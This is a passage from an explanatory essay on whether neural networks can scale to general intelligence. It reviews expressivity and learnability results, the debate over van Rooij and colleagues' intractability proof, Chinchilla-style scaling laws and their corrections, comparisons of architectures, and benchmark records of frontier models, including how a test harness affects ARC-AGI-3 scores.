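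This result also depends on assumptions. The number of written steps has to grow with the length of the calculation, so a few lines of working help little with a problem that takes a million steps. Attention has to pick out exactly the right earlier token as the text gets longer. The steps must also be free of mistakes. A model that makes an uncorrected error in one step per thousand, on average, will finish a thousand steps correctly only about 37% of the time. Like universal approximation, the result shows only that suitable weights exist.

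Many recent models write out intermediate steps, so an objection based on what a transformer can do in a single pass doesn't apply to them without further argument. Like the objection from parity, it describes a real limit of one way of using a network. Defenders of the strictest form of the scaling claim may find this answer less satisfactory, because it depends on using the network differently rather than making it larger.

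### Why many objections are really about learning

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates a number of objections to language models in computer science terms and finds that many are claims about what the models can learn, though they often sound like claims about what the models could ever represent. For example, one common argument is that intelligence requires an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. But the approximation theorems suggest that a large enough network could contain such a model, so the doubt must be about whether training on text would produce it.

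Guerzhoy contrasts this with comparisons of language models to n-gram models, which are much simpler programs that choose each word based only on a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, however much text it learns from. If a transformer were like an n-gram model, its limits would be in what it can represent.

The difference affects how a critic's prediction can fail. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller showed that GPT-2 could not correctly continue "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained only on text could do the task. Guerzhoy takes this to be a claim about learning, although he suspects that it came from an intuition based on n-gram models. He says that GPT-3's success may have refuted the claim. GPT-3 was a larger model of the same general kind, so GPT-2's failure did not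 show a limit on what such models could learn.

### Why training is hard in the worst case

Rosenblatt's guarantee that training will find suitable weights applies only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding just two hidden units makes training NP-complete, so such a guarantee is much harder to obtain.

One NP-complete problem is to seat guests at two tables so that no group on a given list sits entirely at one table. Anyone can quickly check a proposed seating plan. But a method that quickly found a plan whenever one exists would also give a quick solution to thousands of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly. Most mathematicians believe that no such method exists, but this belief, known as P ≠ NP, is still unproved.

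The standard proof turns the seating puzzle into a set of training examples. The network has one input for each guest, two hidden threshold units, A and B, and an output unit that switches on only when both A and B are on. There are three kinds of example:

- with no inputs on, the output should be 1;
- with a single guest's input on, it should be 0;
- with the inputs of all the members of a listed group on, it should be 1.

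Suppose training finds weights that fit every example. Each guest alone must then switch off A or B. The host seats everyone who switches off A at one table and everyone else at the other. If a whole group sat at the first table, each member's input alone would lower A's sum enough to switch it off, and their combined input would lower it further. The output for that group would then be 0, which contradicts the examples. The same reasoning applies to the second table, so the seating plan works. Any working plan is also easy to turn into weights that fit, so a training method that always succeeded quickly would solve every seating puzzle quickly.

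If P ≠ NP, this rules out a fast method that works for every possible set of examples, including sets constructed to be difficult. It doesn't show that the examples people care about are difficult. Minsky himself complained in 1990 that worst-case theories give too much weight to the intractable versions of problems that are usually easier in practice. Developers can also use more than two hidden units, or accept a network that is right most of the time. A larger network can easily fit the same examples, if necessary by giving each group its own hidden unit, although a network that merely memorises its examples may do badly on new ones.

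### What gradient descent can miss

A problem can also be easy to learn by one method and nearly impossible to learn by gradient descent. Suppose a learner receives random strings of *n* bits, each labelled with the parity of a secret subset of the bits. Algebra finds the subset quickly, because each example gives one equation about which bits belong to it, and slightly more than *n* examples are usually enough to solve the equations.

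Gradient descent changes each weight according to an average over many examples. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, the only part of this average that depends on the secret subset is the label multiplied by the weight's effect on the output. If this part is squared and added up over all 2ⁿ possible subsets, the total cannot exceed the average square of the weight's effect. For a typical subset, the useful part of the average is therefore smaller than the weight's usual effect by a factor of about 2^(*n*/2). For 100 bits, this factor is about 10¹⁵. Computers often store weights with around seven significant digits, so rounding would hide the difference between one secret subset and another. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about the subset, even though a network with 100 hidden units could compute the answer.

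The argument depends on averaging. When training uses one example at a time, each label has its full effect on the weights. In principle, a designer could build a network that stores the examples through these weight changes and uses other units to solve the equations. The same approach would let gradient descent imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so gradient descent is not limited in general to easy patterns. The result helps little in practice, because the designer has to know the better algorithm and build it into the network.

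Different training data can also solve the problem. If the examples show the running parity after each bit, the learner only has to notice which bits ever change it. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found in practice that intermediate sums allowed a small transformer to learn multiplication. So both what a transformer can compute and what it can easily learn may depend on whether intermediate steps are available.

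### An attempted proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious negative argument. They claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data. The proof covers every learning method, including those not yet invented, so it would defeat the learning claim as well as the scaling claim.

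Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem they call AI-by-Learning, in which an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* that pairs situations with the ways in which people might behave in them, and her data contain no errors. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person exists. She has to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. The margin over chance can shrink as *n*, the length of a situation's description, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. For example, if there are two possible behaviours and *n* is 100, a margin of 1/*n*² would require her program to be right 50.01% of the time. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

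The proof compares it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which also supplies random examples from a distribution, each consisting of a string of bits and an answer of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of limited length always gives the right answer, or no program of that length beats chance by more than a tiny margin. The task is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

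1. Suppose that some efficient method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to this method, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none exists, because the method would probably have found something better than chance.
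5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible. So no efficient method solves AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the near future will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. Engineers may solve the problem for very simple situations, but the resources required will become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They argue that building the mind in parts would not help, because a feasible way to build and join the parts would also be a feasible way to build the whole.

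### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point is step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* changes meaning there. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 4 does not follow. If AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works for every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

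Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to tasks other than human behaviour. The proof doesn't depend on any property of people, so the same steps would show that no one can feasibly train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, although researchers did so in 2012. The proof would even imply that a program cannot learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. He also compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because logic puzzles in general are. Puzzles in which each condition involves at most two unknowns belong to the same general class, but computers solve them quickly.

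Human behaviour has much more structure than an arbitrary distribution. People mostly play legal moves at chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of a language. A learning method can also have a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, called an inductive bias, and this bias can suit the structure of human behaviour. Weight sharing gave the networks that first did well on ImageNet a bias of this kind.

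One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes nearly every distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that the working on the paper would then be part of the person's behaviour. Including it in the training data may make the learning problem much easier, while omitting it may make the problem impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner has to predict encrypted messages without ever seeing the key. A person following an arbitrary procedure also usually has instructions, which are part of the situation, so a learner has to learn to follow them rather than guess them from the results. No one would expect a person to solve Perfect-vs-Chance from examples, so a machine could be fully human-like without this ability.

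The reply refutes the proof, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. A successful proof in either direction would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Even a repaired proof would only describe how the required computation grows as situations become more complex. A separate calculation would have to show that the computation is already infeasible at the complexity people deal with.

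The disagreement has continued. Guerzhoy lists his reply as a 2026 publication in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest still cite the proof in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article listed by Radboud University, to support their view that AI systems are decoys.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper also argues that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. Anyone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly do this must therefore believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good answer to the claim that producing intelligence is intractable by any means. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, whose claim is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution produced human minds without them.

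## What controlled scaling experiments measure

Researchers use scaling experiments to measure how much enlarging a real network improves it, which the theorems leave open. They train networks that differ only in size, amount of data or computation, fit a curve to the networks' errors, and extrapolate it to a larger network. Then they train the larger network to check the prediction.

For language models, the error is usually the loss. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

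### The first scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four fields, error followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor always divides the error by another fixed factor. For example, with an exponent of 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error. Existing theory did not explain the exponents they found.

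*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did the same for transformers that predict text. The networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor training time was the limit, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. A network's shape mattered much less than its size. For example, a network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The trends showed no sign of levelling off, although Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the loss must eventually stop falling because text can't be predicted perfectly.

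"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised developers with ten times the computation to make the network about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

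L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the penalty for limited training data. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

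Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Halving the size term therefore takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. Neither change affects E. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for size, 0.076, is much smaller partly because their formula has no E, so the exponent describes how the whole loss falls, not just the part that can shrink.

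Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network gets fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher.

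Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers normally reduce over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their networks and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made training on little data look worse than it is. The networks were supposed to differ only in size and data, but some also had an unsuitable schedule. The best settings change with scale, so researchers who keep all settings fixed may not be comparing networks fairly.

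### Correcting the numbers

The constants in the Chinchilla formula were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. Their estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

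The table applies the corrected formula to Gopher, Chinchilla and an imaginary network with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens.

| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

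The hypothetical network would use a hundred times Chinchilla's computation, but the typical probability it assigns to the correct token would be only 15.2%, compared with 13.9% for Chinchilla and 16.2% for an ideal predictor. The predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla is even smaller, yet Chinchilla scored seven points higher on MMLU. Because small changes in loss can matter a great deal, a scaling law has to be very accurate to be useful.

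### How far the formula can be trusted

The Chinchilla formula adds the size term to the data term, which assumes that extra data helps a small network exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 existing training runs and 134 of their own. They found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate improvements add up to. Their formula allows for this with one extra number, k:

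L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E.

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict the loss of runs with more parameters and more data. On their own runs, the average error fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7% with the new one. On the existing runs, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The errors are percentages of the total loss, most of which is E. An error of 2.5% on a loss of 2 is 0.05, about twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

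The two formulas also imply best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of about 100 at the scale of the largest current models. Videau and colleagues report that their formula is closer to the measured trend.

Other recent work also criticizes the Chinchilla formula or the methods for fitting it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the formula's fit as relatively poor and recommends statistical methods that assume no particular formula. In its separate fits for each network size, the data exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines a popular shortcut in which researchers train networks of several sizes with the same amount of compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. According to the paper's title, this method has systematic biases. One possible cause is that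 a parabola is symmetrical, while the curve from the Chinchilla formula is steeper on one side whenever a and b differ.

Even finding the best constants for a given formula takes some care. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which starts the search from each of 4,500 grid points and keeps the best result. The evidence that loss falls smoothly as networks grow is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula, and predictions get less reliable the further they go beyond the runs used for fitting.

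The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the developer's goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model after training. Developers often train a smaller network on far more text because smaller networks are cheaper to run.

### Whether other designs improve with scale

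Scaling laws are probably not unique to transformers. If they were, the evidence would support one implementation but provide little support for the general concept. Hestness and colleagues found scaling laws in four different fields before transformers became the standard, and direct comparisons of architectures show that most designs improve with scale, though not equally.

Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that predates transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on later tokens. This fits the difference in design, because a transformer can look back at every earlier token, while an LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps what it needs from earlier ones in a memory of fixed size.

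For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over a hundred networks of ten kinds, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained each one for the same number of steps on the same English web text. The table gives the loss for some of them, from tiny (16 to 26 million parameters) to extra large (2 to 3 billion).

| Architecture | Tiny | Base | Large | Extra large |
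|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Transformer with gated layers | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not trained |

Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer improved fastest overall as networks grew, even though other designs beat it at some sizes. Researchers who test only small networks can therefore pick the wrong design. Lightweight convolutions, which combine each token only with its neighbours, started almost level with the transformer but barely improved between the last two sizes. The Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less computation, was behind at every size. MLP-Mixers, which replace attention with ordinary layers that mix information between positions, were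 also difficult to scale.

Recurrent layers have since returned in hybrid models that combine them with attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced attention with a modern recurrent design in three-quarters of the layers of a seven-billion-parameter transformer. They trained the hybrid on up to six trillion tokens, with settings close to the original's. The hybrid matched the original's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer.

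Merrill and colleagues explain this by what each kind of layer can compute. Attention layers are good at recalling exact details from earlier text. Recurrent layers are good at keeping track of a changing situation, such as the order of the shuffled cups. A transformer can't do this reliably for long sequences without writing out steps. A hybrid can do both, and it can also do some tasks that neither kind of layer can do alone, such as following the execution of a program. The comparison between the two seven-billion-parameter networks wasn't perfectly controlled, because the hybrid had slightly more parameters and a few different settings. But Merrill and colleagues also ran fully controlled comparisons at smaller sizes, and hybrids again learned more from each token.

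A broad range of neural networks improve with scale, which supports the idea that they can scale to intelligence. How fast a network improves depends on its design, and a few designs benefit little from scale.

### A better constant or a better exponent

An improved design can lower one of the constants in the scaling formula or raise one of the exponents. A lower constant gives the same proportional saving at every scale. Suppose a hybrid always needs 35% fewer tokens than a transformer to reach the same data term. If the data exponent is 0.366 for both, the hybrid's B is about 15% lower, which has the same effect as training the transformer on about 1.5 times as many tokens.

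A higher exponent saves proportionally more parameters as models grow. Suppose two designs perform equally well at the same starting size, and the size exponent is 0.34 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Once the second has grown a thousandfold, the first needs 2.3 times as many parameters to match it. Once the second has grown a millionfold, the first needs five times as many.

Researchers can easily mistake one kind of change for the other. Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each design's results without a separate term, E, for the loss that no network can remove. Suppose two designs have an E of 1.7 and each halve the rest of their loss with every tenfold increase in size. After one such increase, the first design's loss falls from 2.5 to 2.1 and the second's from 2.1 to 1.9. The second has the flatter line, even though its loss is lower at every size. This might explain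 part of the pattern for transformers with gated layers, which start ahead of the standard transformer and then lose their lead. It cannot explain the Performer, which is both worse and slower to improve.

Comparing fitted values of E, the floor of the loss curve, can also mislead. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) extrapolated the losses of hybrids and a transformer to unlimited training. When only the number of tokens increased, all the designs had nearly the same floor, which implies that the transformer would eventually catch up. When computation increased, the transformer had the highest floor, which implies that it never would. The networks in the second comparison had at most 3.4 billion parameters, and the floor is the part of the curve furthest from any measurement, so it is weak evidence that one design is better in the long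 run.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the scaling exponents of current language models are fixed and that changes in data or architecture affect only the constants. If they are right, most new designs reduce the resources needed to reach a given level of performance by a constant factor, but don't change how quickly those requirements grow as performance improves. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) found the same kinds of laws across many architectures and datasets, but their exponents depended on details such as the training algorithm.

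### Why the loss might follow a power law

One explanation treats training examples as points in a space, where a network has to fill in the gaps between them. Ten times as many points make the gaps ten times smaller along a line, but only 10^(1/*d*) times smaller in a space of *d* dimensions. When a network approximated the square of a number with straight segments, its error fell with the square of the spacing. If the same holds in *d* dimensions, the exponent is 2/*d*, and an exponent of 0.34 would mean that the data vary in about six independent ways.

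This explanation predicts that loss falls faster on simpler data, which have fewer dimensions. It also predicts that two network designs have the same scaling exponent if they fill in the gaps between data points equally smoothly.

According to Liu and Gore, the mainstream view is that some skills or facts are needed much more often than others, and that networks learn the common ones first. A simple case shows how this leads to a power law. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*s*), with *s* positive. A network with room for *n* skills learns the *n* most common, and the total frequency of the skills it lacks is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*s*. If *n* is proportional to the number of parameters, the size exponent is *s*.

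The same assumptions give the data exponent. If every skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, rare skills need more text, and the exponent is *s*/(1 + *s*). With the corrected size exponent, *s* = 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.26. The original estimate of 0.28 was close, but the corrected one is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, so the simplest version of the explanation fails. The explanation could still hold if rare skills took fewer examples to learn, perhaps because they build on common ones. This version, like others, predicts that a network acquires particular skills at different sizes, so a smooth average can hide sudden gains in single abilities.

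Liu and Gore instead look for the cause in the network. Language models use a function called softmax to turn their scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the corrections from training get smaller and learning slows down, giving an exponent of one third. Networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Doubling the width halves the error from this interference. Layers partly average out each other's mistakes, so doubling the depth halves another part of the error. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters grows with the cube of either, so the size exponent is also one third.

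On this account, halving the part of the loss that can shrink takes eight times the parameters and eight times the tokens, or 64 times the computation. Results from Chinchilla's family of networks and from another family trained independently are consistent with this. But Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training, where they do not expect the formula to hold, and they say their hypothesis needs further testing. If they are right, a design with better exponents would have to avoid mechanisms that all current language models share. That might count as the kind of new idea that is unnecessary according to the scaling claim.

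### What the loss doesn't show

Two networks can have the same loss and very different abilities. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, a large standard transformer and an extra-large Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, both had a loss of 1.61. After further training on specific tasks, the standard transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, and the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0. A network's results can even get worse as its loss falls. When Tay and colleagues enlarged ALBERT, a network that reuses the same weights in every layer, its loss fell from 2.28 to 2.20, but its score on a reading test dropped from 64 to 27.

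The networks in these examples differ in design or share weights in unusual ways. Within one ordinary family of networks, lower loss usually goes with better results, but the link varies between tasks. After the first stage of training, Merrill and colleagues' hybrid was better than the transformer at mathematics but worse at programming, where it overtook the transformer only after further training on selected data.

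E depends on how predictable the text is and how developers divide it into tokens, so increasing scale can't reduce it. It doesn't measure how far a network is from intelligence, because a network's loss could come close to E if it learned common patterns but still made the rare mistakes that matter most, such as the wrong pronoun in Gwern's example.

Average loss is also a poor measure of whether a network can combine familiar parts in new ways, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia, where loss fell along with the loss on web pages. This shows that improvement carries over to other kinds of text, but those texts may contain mostly familiar combinations.

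A stricter test would withhold particular combinations. A hundred actions, a hundred objects and a hundred places make a million possible instructions. A network could see every action, object and place in training, then be tested only on combinations deliberately left out. Just adding random training examples would blur the result, because each one leaves fewer combinations unseen. If larger networks did better when the same combinations were withheld, this would be evidence that size itself helps with recombination. Extra layers alone did not help in the multiplication experiments by Bai and colleagues, so size is not always enough.

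The Chinchilla formula and its successors also describe only pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning and writing out more reasoning before answering can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so these formulas can't predict how much either will help.

### How much text further scaling needs

Further scaling by the Chinchilla rule requires very large amounts of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run of the size estimated for Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) requires about two trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. A run with a hundred times as much computation requires ten times as many tokens, or about 410 trillion. Useful text is limited, and the best sources run out first. Chinchilla's training already went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times.

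The formula assumes that nearly all the text is new to the network. Liu and Gore doubt that a shortage of text is a fundamental limit. They think loss falls because the network takes more training steps, and that repeated text might work nearly as well as new text once the dataset is large and varied enough. They infer this from their theory, and their fits to existing runs do not test it because those runs mostly used new text.

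Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens when data run short. With a small, fixed dataset, larger networks stopped improving and began to memorise their training examples. They estimated that avoiding this requires about five times as much data for a network eight times as large. But their largest dataset had 23 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of 41 trillion. They also did not adjust their safeguards against memorisation as the amount of data changed. Their result shows that repetition eventually stops helping, but not how soon that would happen with trillions of tokens.

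## What the record of frontier models adds

The scaling experiments compared networks that differed in a few known ways. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely allow such a comparison, because developers usually change the size, data, training method and tools together from one model to the next and publish few details. The record of these models is therefore observational evidence. It covers far larger networks than the controlled experiments do, but it makes the cause of an improvement harder to identify.

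### Three measures of progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks and then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

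By May 2026 METR had too few tasks that were too long for the best models, so it couldn't locate their horizons, the task lengths at which success gives way to failure. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it warned that any value above that was unreliable. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The only figures available here for the update are third-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons double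 every 3.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, about 9 points a year. From August 2025 to September 2026 it rose from 150 to 167, about 16 points a year. The index only compares models with one another, and no score on it corresponds to human intelligence.

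ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed or that it succeeded but took many more actions than the baseline.

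| Model | Released | METR time horizon | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | 167 | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. METR's time horizons are not fully comparable across models. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and Astra's figure comes from the new set of tasks.

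### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each situation, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the past the model can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing only the harness. The standard harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

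OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect on games it keeps hidden. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so neither its size nor its training can explain the gap. Astra did much better when it had somewhere to keep its earlier results, just as the small network could compute the parity of a long input once it had one stored bit.

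Memory doesn't account for all of Astra's lead. In the standard harness, Sol's official score was 7.8%, 55 points below Astra's. This is the fair comparison, although many reports compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Most of the 55 points must come from differences in the weights, which could reflect a larger network, more data or better training. Part of the gain may come from better note-taking. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans, so a trained network was writing its own symbolic descriptions and working from them.

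Extra computation during the test also helped. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, while the total cost fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, presumably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer turns. Scores did not rise steadily with effort, however, since Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort.

### More computation or better methods

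Epoch AI has found that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, yet GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch's index when it came out. Better methods are therefore a likelier explanation for that improvement than greater scale. But one pair of models can't establish that size has stopped mattering. Both networks came from enormous training runs, and some methods may work well only in a network that is already large.

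Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's best estimate is that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR ruled out increased computing power as the source of this speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research.

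This is an estimate of what caused the extra speed, and the underlying rate of progress may still depend on growing computation. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The case for a speed-up relies partly on unreleased models. thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

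A gain from a new method supports the concept more than it supports the scaling claim. If an improvement required a new way of training or a new kind of memory, it is not evidence that a larger network alone would have been enough. But the improved system still relies on a neural network, so the gain shows that neural networks can do more than earlier versions did.

An advocate of scaling can answer that many of the new ideas are small, such as keeping a model's reasoning between turns. If ideas of this size can overcome every obstacle, the scaling claim is strictly false but still a reasonable guide to what will happen. Nobody knows whether they can overcome the obstacles that remain.

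Tools make it even harder to tell how much credit the network deserves. In another ARC-AGI-3 harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and for one maze game it wrote programs that found routes, planned fights and predicted the movements of patrols. These were ordinary programs, so the network did not do the searching itself. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

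### Faulty tests and leaked answers

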